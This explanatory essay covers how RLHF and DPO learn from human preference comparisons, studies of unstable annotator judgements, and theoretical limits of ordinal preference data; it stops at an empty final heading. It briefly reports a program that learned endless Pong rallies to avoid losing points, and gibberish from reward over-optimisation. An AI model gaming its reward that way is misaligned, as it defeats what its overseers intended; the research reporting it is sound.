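# Learning from Human Preference Comparisons: Nuance, Change over Time and the Cost of the Data

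## How a model learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use many such choices to adjust the system so that it gives more answers of the kind people pick. Most work on RLHF now concerns large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word over a very large amount of text. After that first training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows a base model from Meta completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gets the name right but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A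 model trained with RLHF and related methods answers the same prompt in two sentences.

Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good summary of a long document may still see which of two summaries is better. People also find it easier to compare two answers than to give one a mark out of ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that their annotators (the people who make the judgements, usually for pay) could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

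### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the longer answer.

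Those two answers came from two different models, but in ordinary training both come from one. Developers first train the language model further on good example answers and keep a frozen copy of the result, called the reference model. For each prompt, they generate two answers from it. The answers differ because the model gives a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks each word at random according to those probabilities. An annotator reads both answers and chooses one, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer go into the training set. This record is the same whether the annotator wanted the right name, liked the caution or just preferred a full sentence.

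Next, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. They usually build it from a copy of the language model, swapping the last layer, which outputs next-word probabilities, for one that outputs a single score. To get scores out of choices they need a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

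Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. When the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer a is 50%. It rises to 73% when r(a) is higher by 1, and to 95% when r(a) is higher by 3.

Suppose the untrained reward model scores "Jacob Zuma" one point above the Ramaphosa answer, which is the one the person chose. The formula then gives that choice a 27% chance. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this chance, here 1.31. A training step slightly raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The loss falls to 0.31 once the Ramaphosa answer leads by 1 point and to 0.05 at a lead of 3, so further training on this pair changes the scores little. Over a whole dataset, the network learns which features of answers predict people's choices, so it can score answers nobody has judged.

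The scores have no natural zero, so adding 100 to both answers' scores changes no prediction. A score of 4 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a legal one therefore do not show which answer is better. The scores do, however, predict choices between answers that nobody compared. If people choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, each gap in score is about 1. The gap between a and c is then about 2, and the formula predicts that people will choose a over c 88% of the time. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, and the formula derives all six probabilities from three gaps. This greatly reduces the data needed if people's choices actually fit the formula.

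### From a score to a trained model

The language model now trains against the reward model. The objective is to make the following as large as possible, on average over prompts x:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The answers y come from π, the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. If π is ten times as likely as π_ref to give an answer, the penalty lowers the reward for that answer by β × 2.3 points. In each round of the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

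The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what people judged. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, prints samples from a model trained without the penalty to score highly on a stand-in measure of sentiment. The samples are gibberish, and one continuation of a love story includes the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

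The weight β also determines how strongly the model favours preferred answers. In theory, the best possible model under this objective gives each answer with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, so that annotators pick the better one 73% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model gives them in a ratio of 2.7 to 1, which is the same 73%. With β = 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives the answer that annotators chose 27% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a smaller β still pushes the model further towards the preferred answer. The weight also affects how much of its earlier ability the model keeps.

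Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, saw that one can run the same equation backwards. If the best model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the model: r(x, y) equals β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels, and the separate reward model drops out. With w for the chosen answer and l for the rejected one, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

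loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β × log(π(l) / π_ref(l)))

The formula scores an answer by how far the language model has shifted its probability from the reference model's. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the formula predicts at β = 1 that people pick the chosen answer 80% of the time. At β = 0.1 it predicts only 53% for the same shift, so the model has to shift much further to fit the same choices.

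DPO takes less computation because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, it did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, though the models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. DPO still describes the annotator in the same way. As Liu and colleagues point out, it relies on a single hidden score for each answer and on the Bradley–Terry link from scores to choices.

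### Where the method came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest in the subject to tests of taste, smell and the like, where people judge better and their senses tire less when they have only a few samples to compare. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula for chess in 1929, and the Elo ratings of chess players work on a similar principle.

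The model has a good record in food and consumer tests. Bradley reanalysed a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 judgements in all. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted scores predicted 116. Across the whole table he found no reason to doubt the formula, and he reported that it usually fitted well in his fairly long experience with such tests. Where it failed, he often found that one item had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the judgements whenever that item was in the pair. Answers from a language model differ in many characteristics at once, so the formula may not fit comparisons between them as well.

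*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates research on learning behaviour from pairwise preferences to 2011, when it was called preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to large neural networks. Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or steering a simulated robot, and said which clip looked better. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did under ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some Atari games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert with human labels. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons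 that took less than an hour of a person's time.

In a side experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Results were poor because the program's behaviour moved away from what people had judged in the clips. In Pong, such a program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and played endless rallies. Developers of language models therefore often repeat the cycle, collecting fresh comparisons on answers from the partly trained model.

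Researchers extended the method to language models in 2019, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made it standard. The paper described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on annotators' comparisons to follow written instructions. ChatGPT followed and brought wide interest in RLHF. By September 2026, according to Lambert, RLHF had become one part of a longer process called post-training. Much of the training for reasoning now uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training is used for style, tone and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where no answer key exists and people are most likely to differ.

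### What the formula takes for granted

The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. Using it assumes that each person has a settled preference that their choice reveals, that one score per answer works for every person and context, and that the score does not change over time.

The formula assumes that an annotator has settled preferences and reports them with some error. Errors are common when two answers are close in score and almost disappear when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues doubted this even for video clips, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people slip at a steady rate however obvious the choice. With a gap of 3, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring clip then falls from 95% to 91%, and it never exceeds 95% however wide the gap. This correction accounts for carelessness, but not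 for an annotator who had no firm preference to begin with and made one up on the spot.

A single score for everybody can hide disagreement between judges, as in a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which Bradley reprints. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each diet came up in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 once in ten comparisons, and the second chose it seven times in ten. When the two judges' results are pooled, diet 1 wins 8 of 20 comparisons, diet 2 wins 12 and diet 3 wins 10. These totals describe neither judge, because they suggest mild indifference where the two disagreed sharply.

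Language-model data has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects, either between annotators or between annotators and researchers. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The formula can explain such rates by noise alone. Two annotators who give the responses identical scores would agree 61% of the time if the gap between the two responses' scores were 1, and 79% of the time if it were 2. But groups of people with firm and opposite views could produce the same rates, so agreement rates alone are not enough to distinguish noise from real disagreement. Standard training treats both as noise, so the majority's choice prevails.

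The South African example also shows how a comparison can go out of date. Zuma left office in February 2018. A year earlier, "Jacob Zuma" was the correct answer, though a curt one, and a comparison from that year could teach a model the opposite of what the PRISM comparison teaches. Anyone can look up a factual change like this one, but changes in tastes and standards are harder to notice. One can write the formula so that the score depends on the date, but the usual reward model does not include it.

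Casper and colleagues list failures of all these assumptions among the open problems of RLHF. They write that people's preferences are intricate, depend on context and "evolve over time", and that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They class both problems as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method that is no longer RLHF. In their appendix they qualify this slightly, calling the difficulty of representing one person's values a marginal case that better modelling can reduce, and the difficulty of representing a whole society a limitation of AI alignment in general rather than of RLHF in particular.

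A list like this shows that the assumptions are false, which few people would dispute, but not how false they are or how much of the error reaches the finished model. A formula that describes people inaccurately can still be used to train a useful assistant, as the last few years have shown. The more useful questions are how fully comparisons can represent preferences that are subtle, tied to context and liable to change, how many comparisons that takes and what they cost, and how the training affects the model's other abilities.

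## Whether a recorded choice reflects a stable preference

A recorded comparison looks the same whether the annotator firmly thinks one answer is better, made up their mind while reading, misunderstood the question or just clicked on an answer to reach the next item. If the same annotator picks the other answer a week later, the Bradley–Terry model treats the change as noise.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that whether a recorded choice reflects a stable preference is a measurement problem that comes before the question of how to combine different people's judgements. Research on disagreement between annotators mostly challenges the assumption that pooling many judgements recovers the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues instead ask whether each person has a preference at all, and whether the annotation task captures it. In their notation, a person's hidden preference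 about an item is 0, 1 or absent, and researchers see only a response given under particular conditions, such as a wording, an order and a day. Researchers can't tell from one response whether the preference behind it was 1 or absent. To find out, they have to ask again under conditions that should make no difference and see whether the response stays the same. Test–retest reliability is how often a person gives the same response when shown the same items again.

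### What can lie behind a choice

Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave about the same political issues at different times. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the correlation was quite low on several issues, and some answers were close to random. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers explained that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that the distribution of answers shifts a lot when the questionnaire offers "I don't know". Annotators are in the same position when they have to say which of two polite greetings is better.

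In other cases people do care about the matter but have no ready-made ranking, so they build one when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in 1995. Part of his evidence was an effect he and Sarah Lichtenstein had reported in 1971, in which people choose option A over option B but then value B more highly when asked for a number. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two describe the same facts. A constructed preference gives some information about which considerations matter to the person, but a different wording or a different day can bring other considerations to mind.

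Ambiguous wording in the questionnaire can also distort recorded choices. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. They will disagree about which answer is more helpful even if they want the same things from an assistant. Repeating the question does not reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same judgement every time. To detect it, researchers have to interview annotators or compare statistically how different groups respond to related items. Ghafouri and colleagues also class careless reading as a questionnaire problem, though better instructions may not fix it.

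Settled preferences stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, predict what the person does, and fit with the person's other views. Some are firmer than others, so the line between settled and constructed preferences is blurred.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models exist, such as those that give each annotator a reliability parameter, but they think these cases need different treatments. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, rewrite a faulty questionnaire, and use methods that represent disagreement only for people who really disagree. A reliability parameter sets how much weight the training algorithm gives a response, but it doesn't identify which of these remedies is needed.

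### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

The most widely used preference datasets seldom contain a second judgement by the same person on the same answer, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two datasets where they could find them. Both contain ratings instead of pairwise choices. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 without seeing any answers.

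A person can use a slider differently on two occasions and still prefer the same answer both times. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds noise within one person's ratings, and Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons over scores for a similar reason. The two datasets may therefore overstate how often a pairwise choice would change, though by how much is unclear. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, cite earlier work in which annotators' preferences varied less than their ratings, but also a recent comparison that found the two about equally reliable.

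Ghafouri and colleagues began with pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 were (35.7%). Both rates may overstate how unstable people's preferences are. The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers say four of those differ enough that people should rate them differently. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, the answers differed at least slightly, so the gap in scores may only reflect which answer the person preferred.

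They also report that the median PRISM annotator contradicted themselves on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger pool, since their robustness checks found 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. PRISM shows people up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so a pool that large probably includes many different answers to the same prompt, which people are supposed to score differently.

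The strictest comparison in PRISM uses 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differ by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache. Ghafouri and colleagues included only cases with scores at least 15 points apart, so these cases don't show how common such swings are.

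Some of the 44 may also not be repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed each person two answers from the same model, and for a short prompt these could be word for word the same. Several of the printed examples come from the middle of a conversation, so some pairs may be two copies of one answer on the same screen. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, so even the real repeats are probably close together. A person who gives two identical texts very different scores within minutes is being careless or has no opinion, which is different from changing their view over weeks.

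The researchers then sorted the 44 cases by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement faults and 1 a real but unsettled preference. One of the constructed preferences involved a model's noncommittal reply when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model. One person scored the reply 87 and 54, and it can seem either balanced or evasive. One of the measurement faults involved a reply that merely repeated the user's question and was scored 47 and 1. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as evidence that their categories are sound. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which practically guarantees this result. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation and that other researchers might classify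 borderline cases differently.

The evidence on wording is better because it includes the people who were consistent. One researcher judged that three of the seven PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words. Across 281 ratings of these pairs, 70.8% of the differences were within 15 points, 12.5% were between 16 and 30, and 16.7% were larger. Differences of more than 30 points were more common where the harm was less obvious or the language more technical. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. In a supplementary survey of only 15 people, two (about 13%) changed their scores by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings.

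### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

Ghafouri and colleagues state in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but the results in their appendix support smaller effects.

To count flipped labels, the study repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. It did this with all annotators, with the more consistent half, and with the less consistent half. Compared with the full group, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) with the consistent half and for 11 (7.3%) with the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% looks like the sum of the two. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would flip about one label in nine. The 13 points (13.19) are the gap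 between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves are equal, dropping one moves the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The prompts also made flips likely. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to place 64% of their prompts in the middle three of eleven harm levels. When opinion is almost evenly split, the verdict of five people changes easily. Ordinary safety data contains more clear-cut requests, so it would probably show fewer flips.

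Another difficulty is how Ghafouri and colleagues decided who was inconsistent. They did not use repeats here. For each person and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, they divided the variation in the person's ratings by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the theme does not help to predict the rating, which they took as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But Li and colleagues had generated variants of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, so an annotator who judges each request on its details could have a ratio near 1 without ever contradicting themselves. People with high ratios also gave lower harm ratings (the correlation is −0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. Lenient annotators may instead distinguish more between requests on the same theme, while strict ones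 rate the whole theme as harmful.

On either reading, a developer who drops the high-ratio annotators gets a stricter dataset as well as a cleaner one. The developer would be making a policy decision about how cautious the model should be, but calling it quality control. Screening applicants would be a poor substitute for the filter, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio, which varied more between themes than between people. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting improves a reward model.

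### Asking for the same choice again

RLHF assumes that a recorded choice reflects a stable preference. A direct test would show people the same two answers twice and ask each time which they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, in a study of whether people like it when an assistant uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and for each question the researchers generated one answer with access to the person's stored memories and one without. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

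Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). When they had first called an answer much better, they picked it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better.

If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a true rate from 57% to 77%, and with a rate from 41% to 74% for slight preferences. These ranges would be wider if they accounted for all the comparisons coming from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but chance alone could produce it. People who come back for a second session may also be more conscientious than those who don't.

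Even so, the overall figure can be interpreted using the Bradley–Terry model. If a person picks A with probability p each time, independently, the two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, a score gap of about 1.4. By the same calculation, strong preferences correspond to choosing the favoured answer about 85% of the time and slight ones to about 71%. A typical choice in this study therefore reflected a real leaning, but a single click had a fair chance of recording it wrongly.

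The rate at which participants agreed with their own earlier choices also falls within the range of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues collected for agreement between different people. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed. To separate disagreement between people from instability in one person's choices, a dataset needs both rates for the same items.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, not which they preferred, and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable, but similarity is easier to judge than quality. Different annotators agreed more about similarity of form (a correlation of 0.69) than of meaning (0.45).

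*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a consistency check that doesn't require annotators to judge the same pair twice. If an annotator prefers the first of three texts to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, the choices form a cycle that fits no ranking. The check needs no extra comparisons when the pairs already overlap. It detects random choices less often than repeating a pair does, because random choices among three texts produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, while random answers to a repeated pair disagree half the time. A cycle can also arise when a person judges two pairs by grammar and the third by fluency.

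To study how people arrive at a choice, De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers, so that 300 annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Annotators went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials, most often to the answer they ended up choosing, and they tended to skip the later parts of answers. Longer reading times and more movement between the texts went with lower agreement between annotators. These results fit the idea that people work out their preference while reading, but they don't prove it, since someone with a settled view might also go back for a last look.

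Asking annotators to judge some items twice is cheap enough to become routine. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and calculate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to estimate consistency across the whole dataset but not to measure each annotator's consistency precisely, since someone who agrees with themselves 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90% on 20 items. Repeats also test only whether people make the same choice when they reread the answers, and people may judge an answer differently once they have acted on it.

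### What an unstable choice is still worth

Defenders of current practice reasonably reply that comparisons record people's preferences well when one answer is plainly better, because people then have a settled view. When the difference is subtle, they argue, a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that a model can learn. The Bradley–Terry model represents this preference as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this argument.

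Random guessing also does limited harm. Suppose half the annotators have a weak preference and choose A 75% of the time, while the other half have no opinion and choose at random. Together they choose A 62.5% of the time. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5, but A still scores higher, and more comparisons will make the estimate of the gap more precise. If the annotators without an opinion instead choose the longer answer 80% of the time, and B is longer, the combined share for A falls to 47.5% and the reward model ranks B first. More data of the same kind then only makes that ranking more certain.

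Unstable judgements matter most when they lean in a direction unrelated to quality. PluriHarms has an example without such a lean and one with it. For the two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual changes cancelled out. For the two reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction overall. Averaging over more annotators would help in the first case but not the second. Seven pairs are far too few to show which is more common, and these are ratings of requests, not comparisons of answers. A similar test on pairs of answers, with the order and wording varied, would be more informative about RLHF than counting inconsistent people.

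The reply about clear differences also has a limit. People judge those comparisons most reliably, but developers need them least, because they now use preference training mostly for style, tone and other subtle qualities. Slight preferences were so unstable that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built and tested its model only on pairs where participants had called one answer much better, which kept 291 of 673 strict preferences. This is a sensible way to get a clean test, but filtering training data in general this way would discard most of the nuance that the comparisons were meant to capture.

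### Preferences as evidence of something else

A more fundamental objection would apply even if every annotator made the same choice every time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are not the basic facts about what people want. A preference in the technical sense only ranks one option above another, without including the reason. People form preferences by applying and weighing richer concepts, such as honesty, health or humour. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each standard, makes the standards comparable where possible, and then decides.

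People can make the same choice for different reasons, which lead to different choices elsewhere. A repeat test might confirm that the choice about the South African president was stable, but it would not show whether the reward model should reward accuracy, caution or full sentences in an answer about medicine. Many comparisons can narrow this down if they separate the reasons, for instance by including correct answers that are curt. If correct answers in the dataset are also usually longer, stable choices will not separate the reasons.

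People may also be unable to choose between two options even if they don't find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better, yet a small improvement to one would not decide the choice, as it would if the options were equal. An annotator might feel this way about a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vaguer one. If forced to choose, they could pick one today and the other next week. This annotator has strong views about both answers, but a repeat test would give the same result as for someone who did not care at all. The Bradley–Terry model would estimate a gap of zero between the answers in both cases.

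Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward learning suits narrow contexts, such as travel planning or maths homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They object to making an individual's preferences the target for a general assistant, because those preferences can be incomplete, changeable or bad. They propose that developers instead align an assistant with standards that fit its role and that the people it affects could agree to. They think a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person and refuse to help harm others.

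They also point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Developers ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy more, so the choices are evidence about a standard. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take up the same critique in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and suggest that the field seldom makes this distinction. They read 94 papers on value alignment, found that most never define values, and concluded that these papers rely heavily on preferences instead.

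Under this proposal, if the annotator is applying a standard, a flipped choice is an error of judgement or a sign that the standard is vague, and one can try to fix it by writing the standard more precisely. That is an advantage over asking for bare preferences, where there may be no right answer. But annotators may still apply a standard inconsistently. "Helpful" is a standard, and annotators read it in at least three ways. People still have to interpret written principles, and an annotator who gives the same text a 47 and a 1 would apply a principle no more reliably. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for what comparisons should be evidence of, but do not test whether annotators apply role standards more consistently than they report preferences. The same repeat test could answer that if people judged the same pairs of answers twice under each kind of instruction.

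## What comparisons leave out about strength of preference

Even if an annotator would make the same choice every time, the comparison doesn't show how much that choice matters. "A is better than B" is recorded the same way whether A corrects dangerous medical advice or a spelling mistake. Economists call this kind of feedback ordinal because it gives only an order, whereas cardinal feedback also gives the size of the difference.

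Strength of preference matters because a model can't improve its answer to each prompt separately. The same weights produce all of its answers, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move overall, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it had started. Some of these increases may only mean that the model generalised poorly from noisy choices. Others are probably real trade-offs, and the comparisons don't show whether they were worth making.

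### A compromise that loses most comparisons

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a small example of a bad trade-off. A model has three strategies for answering three prompts from users, but it can't tell the prompts apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. Each answer has a utility, a number for how good it really is. The utilities below reproduce the rankings and totals in the paper, with its two free parameters set to α = 0.1 and β = 0.8.

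| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Strategy C is worth 1 − α on each of the first two prompts and β on the third. Its total is 2 − 2α + β, which exceeds A's total of 2 whenever β is more than twice α. Standard RLHF still picks A because it ranks the strategies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival it beats. The same rule also operates across people who disagree. In this example, the choice yields 2 units of utility when 2.6 were possible.

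A beats C by 0.1 on each of the first two prompts and loses to it by 0.8 on the third. C has the higher total, but each result counts as one win. If C were worth only 0.1 on every prompt, every comparison would come out the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. A method that receives only the comparisons has to give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong however many comparisons it collects.

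Whitfill and Slocum prove the general point with two prompts. Two models differ only on those prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but each cares more about a different prompt. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

### How large the loss can be

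A model that can't tell any prompts apart is very crude, and Zhao and colleagues themselves call it silly. A model that could tell the third prompt from the other two would use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3. Real models distinguish many prompts, and real reward models score each answer given its prompt.

Their main result, Theorem 3.3, shows that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, some assignment of utilities to answers leaves the trained model far short of the best model the developer could have reached from the same starting point. The ratio of the best model's utility to the trained model's grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so quadrupling the number of strategies doubles the bound. The theorem holds even if the developer has unlimited computing power and can collect any number of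 error-free comparisons during training. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give the size of the loss for a particular model.

In the proof, an opponent sets the utilities last. The model can't separate all prompts, so the opponent can divide them into groups that every trainable version of the model mixes together. Each group has its own best strategy and a fixed ranking of the rest. The algorithm receives these rankings and commits to a model. Among prompts that this model treats alike, there must be at least one group's best strategy that it rarely uses. The opponent then sets the utilities so that the choice of strategy matters enormously for the prompts where that strategy is best and hardly at all for the others. The comparisons stay the same, but the model rarely uses the best strategy on the prompts where the choice matters most.

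The theorem assumes that a model learns all its strategies, which the researchers call circuits, in its first training, and that preference training only changes which prompts go to which strategy. They cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example works well and that reasoning behaviour already appears in base models, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is still debated. They also assume that there are far more prompts than strategies or internal categories, which is easier to accept for a general assistant.

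The bound is for the worst case. Every algorithm does badly on some objective, but real preferences might rarely resemble that objective. If annotators' preferences were about equally strong on every prompt, counting wins would work reasonably well.

### Reasoning habits as the compromise

Zhao and colleagues think real preferences resemble the bad case when a model has to reason. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck a step or try another approach. They selected ten reasoning and mathematics problems and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify each instance of backtracking in the answers of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model. The vast majority corrected nothing. They take this as a sign that the model can't detect when a check is necessary and has learned to check all the time, which makes its answers to easy problems somewhat longer and helps it solve some hard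 ones.

Suppose a careful strategy and a direct one both solve 80% of problems, and only the careful one solves the remaining 20%. If annotators find the careful answer slightly tedious when both are right, the direct strategy wins 80% of the comparisons. If a correct answer has a value of 1 and the tedium lowers it by 0.05, the careful strategy loses an average of 0.04 per problem to tedium and gains 0.2 from the extra correct answers. The annotators are judging correctly, since the shorter of two correct answers is usually better for the person who asked.

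To test whether annotators would reject backtracking, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer questions from two collections of test problems, MATH and LiveBench, and paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator. Under instructions modelled on the ones OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT, it preferred the direct answer in 78% of MATH pairs and 52% of LiveBench pairs, and the backtracking answer in 22% and 41%. When the instructions only asked which solution was better, it preferred the direct answer in 94% and 70% of pairs. It also preferred the direct answer when comparing the shortest answer of each kind, in 72% of MATH pairs and 56% of LiveBench pairs under the first instructions, and in 78% and 70% under the second.

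No human took part in the test, and the sample was small. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 18 MATH pairs and 27 LiveBench pairs. With 27 pairs, the LiveBench result of 52% against 41% would be 14 pairs against 11. The MATH result is clearer, but it shows only what one language model prefers.

The issue is now less pressing for mathematics and code, because developers train reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, where a careful strategy gets full credit for the hard problems it solves. Zhao and colleagues are more concerned about tasks such as research reports and trip planning, where people have to judge the result and it can succeed to many different degrees.

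### Reading strength from the frequency of choices

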